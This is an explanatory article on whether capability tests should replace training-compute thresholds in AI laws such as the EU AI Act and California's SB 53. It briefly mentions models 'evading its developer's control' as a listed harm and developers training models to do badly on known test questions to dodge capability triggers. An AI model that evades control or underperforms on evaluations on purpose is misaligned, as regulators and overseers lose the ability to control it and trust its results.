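# When and how capability tests could replace compute thresholds in AI regulation

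## What are compute thresholds and capability triggers?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. A capability trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once someone shows or judges that a model has a specified capability, such as guiding a person through making a dangerous pathogen. Lawmakers who are worried about a small group of advanced general-purpose models, but cannot name them in advance, can use either test to tell each developer whether the law applies. As of October 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use a compute threshold for this purpose.

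California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA archive of AI laws). The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon or evading its developer's control. However, the statute covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It uses training compute as a proxy for a model's potential to cause these harms, which is harder to measure.

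### Training compute and how to estimate it

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

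FLOP here always means a total number of operations. The same letters often appear in descriptions of a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. A slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one that runs for a month, and a compute threshold treats the two alike.

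For a standard language model, an outsider can estimate the total from two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training procedure then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

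Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A set of 16,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need a little over two months to do this much computation. The total is nearly four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 operations and well short of the 10^26 in the American state laws. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

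The formula is an approximation. It leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, the parameter count should include only the active ones. It also covers only one training run, whereas the three state laws count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Their definitions do not mention inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a query or carry out a task. Nor do they mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains much of the larger one's ability. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature dropped that provision in March 2026, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation,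 a think tank.

### What makes a capability trigger

A capability trigger has to specify an ability, what counts as evidence of it, and when that evidence is sufficient. The evidence usually comes from a capability evaluation, which is one or more tests of what a model can do. The result depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. The definition above includes the words "or judges" partly because someone has to decide what the results mean.

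The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, compares capability thresholds with compute and risk thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says compute thresholds are easy to understand and measure but only loosely tied to danger. Risk thresholds would directly cap the estimated probability and size of a harm, much as aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum considers risk thresholds the most meaningful of the three but the hardest to apply to AI, because there is little historical data and the ways a model might fail are poorly understood. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

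That judgment comes from companies that write capability thresholds for themselves, so a reader may want to discount it a little, but the reasoning holds up well enough without the Forum's authority. The Forum also concedes that capability is itself an indirect proxy for risk, because the harm a capable model does also depends on who can use it and what protections surround it. A law that moved from compute to capability would use a closer proxy for danger but still wouldn't measure danger directly.

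Either kind of trigger can miss a dangerous model (a false negative) or catch a harmless one (a false positive).

### The compute thresholds now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in government policy, according to Pistillo and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but all three state laws use its figure of 10^26 operations.

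The EU has two compute thresholds. The upper one, 10^25 FLOP, creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which the provider may contest with evidence about the model's capabilities (law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It applies to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General-purpose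 AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the duties at each level.

The enacted texts are the best guide to the two newer state laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The signing dates come from two law firm publications, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. In the table, "large" developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

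| Law | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | Main duties above the line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Applies since August 2, 2025 | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate risks; report serious incidents | Technology's Legal Edge; European Commission |
| EU Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 | Technical documentation; copyright policy; public summary of training content | PPC Land; European Commission |
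| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Report to the federal government on training and on safety-test results | Pistillo and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later modifications | In force since January 1, 2026 | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework, regular summaries of risks from internal use | AGORA |
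| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 27, 2026 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | New York State Senate; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 6, 2026 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Illinois General Assembly; Hunton |

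The figures in the second column do not all carry the same legal weight. The three states define a "frontier model" as one above 10^26, regardless of what it can do. The EU's 10^23 figure is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model above it falls outside the category if it does only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and that a model below it may still fall inside if it is competent across a wide range of tasks. The Commission's draft proposed 10^22, and the final version raised the figure tenfold. This changed the starting point of the inquiry but not the underlying test of generality.

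### Scope triggers and safeguard triggers

Every threshold in the table is a scope trigger, meaning that it helps determine which models or developers a set of rules covers. A safeguard trigger then determines which protections a model already covered must have, for example how tightly the developer must guard the model's parameters against theft.

SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and capability triggers. The number of computing operations used to train a model determines whether its developer is covered. A covered large developer must then publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies protections based on those assessments. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement almost word for word. All three statutes leave the developer to decide which capabilities call for which protections.

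The working examples of safeguard triggers are therefore in company documents, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of these documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) against two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it classified the reasoning version as High in biology. Google DeepMind's framework defines five Critical Capability Levels and ties security tiers to them.

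"Replacing compute with capability" means different things at the two stages. On the safeguard side, the state laws have no compute threshold to replace because they already refer to capabilities. The open questions there are whether a regulator should write the triggers that developers now write for themselves, and who should run the tests. On the scope side, lawmakers would replace the 10^26 figure with a description of abilities. The Center for Data Innovation argues for something close to this. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to develop and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm.

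Capability tests are also harder to use for deciding which developers a law covers than for deciding when safeguards apply, partly because of timing. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so some duties can bind the company before it has a finished model to test. Safeguards mostly matter when a developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and by then the model can be tested.

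Mistakes also have larger consequences at the scope stage. Suppose an evaluation misses a dangerous ability. If the evaluation was a safeguard trigger, the developer releases the model with too little protection but must still publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical incidents. If it was a scope trigger, the model falls outside the law, and nobody has a legal reason to examine it again. A false positive at the safeguard stage leads to unneeded protections on one model, while at the scope stage it can bring a company with a harmless product under the whole statute.

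A capability-based scope trigger also needs a preliminary rule about which models to test, because somebody has to test models that the law does not yet cover. A compute threshold needs no such rule, because any developer can easily count its own operations.

This helps explain why even supporters of compute thresholds make only modest claims for them. Pistillo and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts it at best as an initial filter. On that view, compute would still determine which models the rules cover, and capability would guide the decisions that follow. The Forum leaves open how the two kinds of threshold should work together.

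The question is whether capability should replace compute as the scope trigger, serve as the safeguard trigger, or do both, and under what conditions. California law already lists some criteria for the scope trigger. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. A count of operations does well on all three, and the department will have to apply the same criteria to any capability test proposed as a scope trigger.

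## Why do regulators start from compute?

A regulator who wants to cover dangerous AI models has to pick something to measure before anyone knows which models are dangerous. The fullest argument for picking compute comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford. They compare eleven possible measures, from parameter counts to the harm a model has already done, mainly on six properties. These are their ratings for the two measures that matter here:

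| Property | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Available before training | Yes | No, only before release |
| Outside verification | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium |
| Correlation with development cost | High | Medium to high |

The ratings are a first pass, according to Heim and Koessler, and reflect judgment more than measurement. Compute does worse only on correlation with risk, but risk is the reason for having the law. Heim and Koessler argue that the other five properties matter enough to make up for this weakness, at least for deciding which models to look at.

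### What the six properties are worth

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Models with lower loss tend to do better on useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because people can misuse them in more harmful ways and rely on them more heavily. Each link holds only roughly, so they describe compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk. A capability test measures ability directly, so it avoids the first two steps but still relies on the third.

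A threshold should be easy to measure so that a company and a regulator can reach the same answer. Small differences in the wording of a prompt can change the results of a capability test, and researchers use at least three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

How to count compute is also open to some dispute. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it, while the EU and the American states also count later stages. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about a fifth of its R1 model's compute for those later stages. They also found no standard method for counting compute. Disagreements of this size matter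 only for models close to a threshold, since the EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

Compute thresholds can identify a model before training begins, which capability tests can't do, and some duties lose much of their value if they start late. For example, a developer needs good security from the start because a thief can steal a model's parameters during training. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and companies plan them carefully. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows it will cross a threshold about one to three weeks before the main run begins. That is short notice for a regulator, but still more than a capability test provides, since it gives no notice before training. Researchers have tried to forecast capabilities before training, but Heim and Koessler judge those forecasts highly unreliable because the forecasters disagree so much.

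Regulators could verify a developer's compute use from outside, without taking the developer's word for it. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so an inspector could compare a developer's declared total with its bills without seeing the model's design or training data. An inspector checking a capability result needs access to the model and may have to repeat the test. However, the compute checks are mostly still proposals. Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive verification to have limited feasibility without new legal powers or international agreements. Regulators would also have to find undeclared training runs.

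Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. A developer can evade a capability test without weakening its model, by choosing favorable tests or training the model to do badly on known questions. The argument for compute is weaker when methods improve, because better methods produce the same capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler classify this as ordinary progress, not circumvention. They may be right about the developer's motives, but the regulator still misses the model. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies might find creative ways to account for their compute, and they cite a proposal to monitor compute use below the threshold for signs of this.

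The last property is cost. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^25 run would cost about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. Few startups or university groups can spend that much, so most fall below the threshold. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. On that trend, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million in 2026. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by covering a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million.

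More capable models generally cost more to develop, so a capability trigger would also tend to catch richer companies. But capability tests are expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon after the veto, argues that without a compute filter every developer would have to run them on every new model. It argues that this would hurt startups most, and that testers would spend their time on thousands of predictably harmless models. This assumes there is no other cheap filter. The essay considers the number of users and the money spent on a model, and rejects both as less closely related to performance than compute is.

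### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should attach heavier consequences only to more precise measures. Because compute is a crude measure, they think crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The protections the model needs should then depend on the results. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as tight security, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

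Other areas of law already use a simple measurement to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and conducts a detailed study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Regulators use that threshold to decide which platforms must be assessed, not to determine which ones are dangerous.

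Using compute as a filter limits the harm from false positives. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, but can then release it. False negatives are a bigger problem, because models below the threshold never reach the tests. EU law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The three American state laws have no such provision. Heim and Koessler call the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided" because the two complement each other. This is reasonable as long as the filter catches most of the models that matter, but it doesn't address the risk from those the filter misses.

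Erben and colleagues make a narrower claim, that compute should be used to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, not to track a fixed level of capability. This is easier to defend because compute can be good enough to draw up a shortlist even if it is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. They recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower threshold would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

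Lennart Heim co-wrote this study, the paper with Koessler and the article by Pistillo and colleagues, so the agreement among the three should count for less than agreement among three independent sources. However, the Frontier Model Forum and Transformer reach much the same position.

### The legal case

Compute appeals to lawyers mainly because companies can use it to determine in advance whether a law applies to them. Pistillo and colleagues observe that under a capability trigger, a developer could be sure only after paying to train the model. Evaluators who use different methods may also disagree, and a small disagreement could decide whether the law covers the model. A compute threshold can also make vague wording more precise. For instance, the G7's 2023 code of conduct addresses organizations developing "the most advanced AI systems", and a threshold could settle which organizations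 those are.

Pistillo and colleagues also argue that compute could matter under existing law, even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that trains a model with far more compute than earlier models has reason to expect greater capabilities, and so greater potential for misuse or theft. If the company has publicly promised to match its security to its models' capabilities, that promise might create a duty of care, and a court could use compute to help decide how much security the company owed. Breaking the promise might also support a false advertising claim.

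Government agencies writing new rules could also use a compute threshold to limit how many companies the rules affect, and therefore what the rules cost. More speculatively, the Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in an AI medical device's training compute as one sign that the device needs another review.

These are suggestions about what courts and agencies might do, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that courts have rarely imposed tort liability for defective software. Where test results exist, they would usually be better evidence than compute. A company whose own evaluation showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, regardless of how much compute it had used. Compute would be most useful as evidence against a company that never ran the test and might otherwise plead ignorance.

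### Dangers nobody has named

Defenders of compute thresholds also argue that tests find only the dangers people think to test for. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want an international system that could halt very large training runs, and one of them works at PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. They say aviation regulators have historical data and know how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge about advanced AI. Evaluations for a list of known dangers will therefore, in their view, miss the unknown ones. Pistillo and colleagues similarly say a compute threshold creates a presumption of higher risk, especially from dangerous capabilities that are still unknown.

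There is some evidence that new abilities can surprise developers. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an illusion, because marking answers only as right or wrong hides gradual improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

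A compute threshold can't detect an unknown danger. It flags two models with the same training compute, even if only one has a hidden ability. The flag gives the regulator a reason to examine both, but finding the danger depends on the examination. If the law then requires only a fixed list of tests, the unknown danger will go unnoticed, just as it would have without the threshold. Open-ended duties work better because experts can probe a model without a fixed list, incident reports can reveal problems nobody predicted, and good security limits the damage from a stolen model whatever its abilities. The halt that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would also work against unknown dangers, because nobody would have to identify them first, but it would stop harmless models too.

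A broad measure of capability might flag many of the same models. The research organization Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject categories. A model that does well on many existing tests will therefore probably do well on a new one, although this is less certain if the new test measures an ability unlike any in the existing tests.

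The argument from unknown dangers therefore works much better against a short list of danger tests than against general measures of capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves suggest using broad evaluations to adjust the compute threshold when newer models reach the same performance with less compute. Compute still has an advantage over a general score because it is available before training.

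The argument also does little to support any particular threshold. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic came at about one five-thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. A small model built for biological design could pose an unknown danger while using far less compute than that threshold. If the worry is about abilities that no earlier model has had, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow.

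### How closely compute has tracked capability

The largest sample comes from Erben and colleagues, who chart training compute against loss for 231 language models. The study describes the correlation between more compute and lower loss as strong but gives no coefficient. The data come from a March 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers, including Jaime Sevilla, who also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study. Even the newest models in the chart are therefore more than two and a half years old.

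Loss is also only an indirect measure of the capabilities these laws are meant to address. Erben and colleagues report only a weak correlation between compute and performance averaged over many tasks, though they think it is strong enough to predict benchmark scores. They say compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for a law about catastrophic risk, because helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid is an individual task.

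The relationship between compute and capability looks tighter when the training method stays the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examined two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. The paper measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. On logarithmic scales, the results fell near a straight line that flattened somewhat for the models with the most compute. After adjusting for how efficiently each training run used its compute, the paper calls the fit "reasonably accurate" over about four orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also reports that benchmark accuracy rises predictably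 with training compute, and offers a formula developers can use to plan large models.

These results are good evidence that more compute makes a model more capable when little else changes. But a regulator has to compare models from different companies, trained with different methods in different years. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, comes closer to that comparison. On its two benchmarks, accuracy rose with compute, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 scored higher than older models trained with the same amount.

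Denain also had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimate of their training compute. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* likewise says that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the models these laws are most meant to cover, and none of the samples includes a model from 2026. Even Erben and colleagues, who want to keep compute thresholds, say that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened as developers rely more on other stages and on computation when the model is used.

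## How far has training compute come apart from capability?

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, developers used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute for pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. More pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model. Epoch AI gives those figures in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, and argues that the link between pre-training compute and capability has been weakening since. Some causes lower the compute needed for a given ability, while others move compute to places where the laws don't count it.

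### Cheaper routes to the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through cleaner data, better architectures and better training procedures. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. They express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. If that factor is r, the time until the requirement has fallen tenfold is:

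years = log 10 ÷ log r

The table applies this to the 10^26 figure, which entered US policy in October 2023.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in October 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations of training compute in 2023, the US threshold, now takes less than the EU threshold of 10^25.

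The 3x figure comes from a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses it. Combined with the falling price of computation, the 3x figure implies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly fourfold a year.

The 60x figure is the top of the range of published estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the paper argues that governments should preserve their ability to halt AI development. The figure may hold for a short period or for one way of measuring capability, but it is hard to believe as a general rate. One of the chips in the Llama example could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two weeks, and nobody has shown a near-frontier model trained on a single chip in that time.

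A more recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 existing scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and fitted this equation to them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The equation doesn't include compute, so the resulting capability scores can be used to test how much compute each level of capability requires. Using these scores, Ho and colleagues find efficiency gains that are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

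Their method reduces every ability to one number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and several did worse on a test involving images. An efficiency rate for general ability may therefore be wrong for a particular dangerous ability. There is also little direct evidence about the largest models because, as Erben and colleagues point out, the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive at that scale. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a smooth yearly rate that fits the last five years can still give a regulator a poor forecast for next year.

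Sara Hooker, who headed the AI company Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes it for policymakers. Hooker argues that the link between compute and capability is too unstable to regulate by, since data quality, architecture and later optimization can matter as much as scale. Her examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. She also argues that risk depends on factors compute doesn't measure, such as where people use a model.

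This comparison overstates the problem a little, because it is based on parameters, while the laws set thresholds in operations. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for the small Llama model. By the standard formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model took 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon, the weaker model, still used about five times as much compute, although that is a smaller gap than the more than twentyfold difference in parameters. Cohere also has a commercial interest here, since it competes with larger developers by selling smaller models.

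Dean Ball, a policy writer, thinks this erosion has an economic cause that regulators can't remove. His 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts compute with capital, which US law uses to decide how strictly to regulate a bank. Banks generally want to grow, but compute is an expense, so AI developers have a reason to use less of it when they can get the same result. A legal threshold gives them another reason. Ball's example is a Cohere model that, about a year after the original GPT-4 was released, outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters.

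Ball is right that any given ability takes less compute to reach over time, but leading developers have kept using more compute in total. Erben and colleagues reply that the industry has put its efficiency gains into larger models, and that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A company that wants the best model will use both better methods and a larger budget. Ball's argument therefore applies mainly to companies that are content to match last year's best model, whose models increasingly fall below a fixed compute threshold.

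### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers now use it heavily to teach models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o this kind of training. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely improved the scores.

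On the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. The best available models gained about 0.55 a year, so the difference is about eleven months of progress at the frontier. Part of o1's gain over GPT-4o comes from longer reasoning at the time of use, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described at its release as its largest model, scores 2.09, slightly below the small reasoning model o1-mini at 2.16.

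DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because the company published more about it. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model solved 10 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. After 8,000 steps, which together took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, it solved 71 percent.

The laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they add up all operations as if each contributed equally to capability. A model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 10 percent more in reinforcement learning totals 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below the American threshold, however much the reinforcement learning improved its abilities.

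Defenders of compute thresholds answer that reinforcement learning works only on a strong pre-trained model, so advanced ability still requires large training runs. Epoch AI agrees that a strong base is necessary. The gap between compute and capability may also shrink as developers do more of this training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't last, because a single tenfold increase from 10 percent of pre-training compute makes reasoning training as large as pre-training. Once reasoning training takes up much of the compute budget, it will raise totals and bring more reasoning models over the threshold. The gap would then be widest in the early phase, when a small amount of new training yields a large improvement, and it could return with the next technique of this kind.

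### Distillation and synthetic data

A distilled model copies the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible answers, or trains on text the teacher generated. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute used to train the original. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers like distillation because small models are cheaper and faster to run.

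A full count of the compute behind a student model would include training the student, training its teacher, and running the teacher to generate training data. Epoch AI says current policies typically count only the first. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text generated by GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Developers also train separate reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and their compute usually isn't counted either.

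Erben and colleagues would count the computation a teacher model uses to produce detailed signals for one particular student. They would leave out the teacher's own training, and also ordinary synthetic text, because a developer can reuse it for other models just as it reuses text written by people. Counting synthetic text would also be hard to enforce, since an auditor often can't tell whether a dataset contains it or which model wrote it. The AI Act's explanatory text, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

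Small models also imitate large ones only in part, which limits the distillation problem. In experiments that Erben and colleagues describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2 percent of its original compute. Researchers had earlier needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent. But small models still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. This is reassuring if the law is about broad ability, but less so if it is about catastrophic misuse, where one narrow skill may be enough.

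### Computation at the time of use

The mechanisms so far all involve training, but a developer or user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer, try many times, or use tools. None of the thresholds counts this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Ansari offers the hundredfold figure as an illustration, without an experiment to support it.

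The software around a model can also make it more capable without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by giving them access to tools and files.

The expense of running a model limits how far extra computation at use can substitute for training, but it matters least in the most worrying case, where someone wants a single dangerous result. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion active parameters attempts a task 1,000 times and writes 10,000 tokens on each attempt, it uses 2 × 10^18 operations, or one five-hundred-thousandth of a training run of 10^24 operations. One person would barely notice that expense, though a company that did this for millions of customers every day would soon have been better off training a better model. Repeated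 attempts help only if the person can recognize success, which is easier when breaking into a computer system than when designing a pathogen.

Erben and colleagues consider most inference compute outside the purpose of a threshold for developers, because the people who use a model decide how much inference to run. They would count inference that a developer runs as part of training. This is a sensible way to count compute, but a fixed training figure still can't account for inference by users, because a developer can't know in advance how much they will run. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters that governments could monitor. The example above doesn't need a large cluster, although a task that requires months of autonomous work by many copies of a model might.

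### Training spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over several data centers can make compliance with a compute threshold harder to verify, because an inspector who looks for one very large cluster may not find one. It does not lower the compute a model needs, and the total counts toward the threshold wherever the operations take place.

Developers have ordinary reasons to want decentralized training. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, another Hyperdimensional essay, Ball notes that five sites drawing two gigawatts each may be easier to build than one drawing ten. Universities could also pool their small clusters. But the technical obstacles are substantial. The sites must keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters during training, and the speed of light in fiber-optic cable limits how fast they can do this. Ball did not know when he wrote the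 essay whether the method would work across data centers owned by different companies or across different types of chip, and he thought training across millions of personal devices was unlikely.

This is probably the least important of the five mechanisms for the laws now in force, because they rely mostly on companies' own declarations, and the largest companies can hardly hide that they train large models. It would matter much more under an international agreement to cap training, the case Barnett has in mind. He suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory or size of the clusters they leave unmonitored, though this would make monitoring more intrusive.

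### A fixed line also catches more models

Larger budgets push more models over a compute threshold, even as better methods let capable models stay under it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year.

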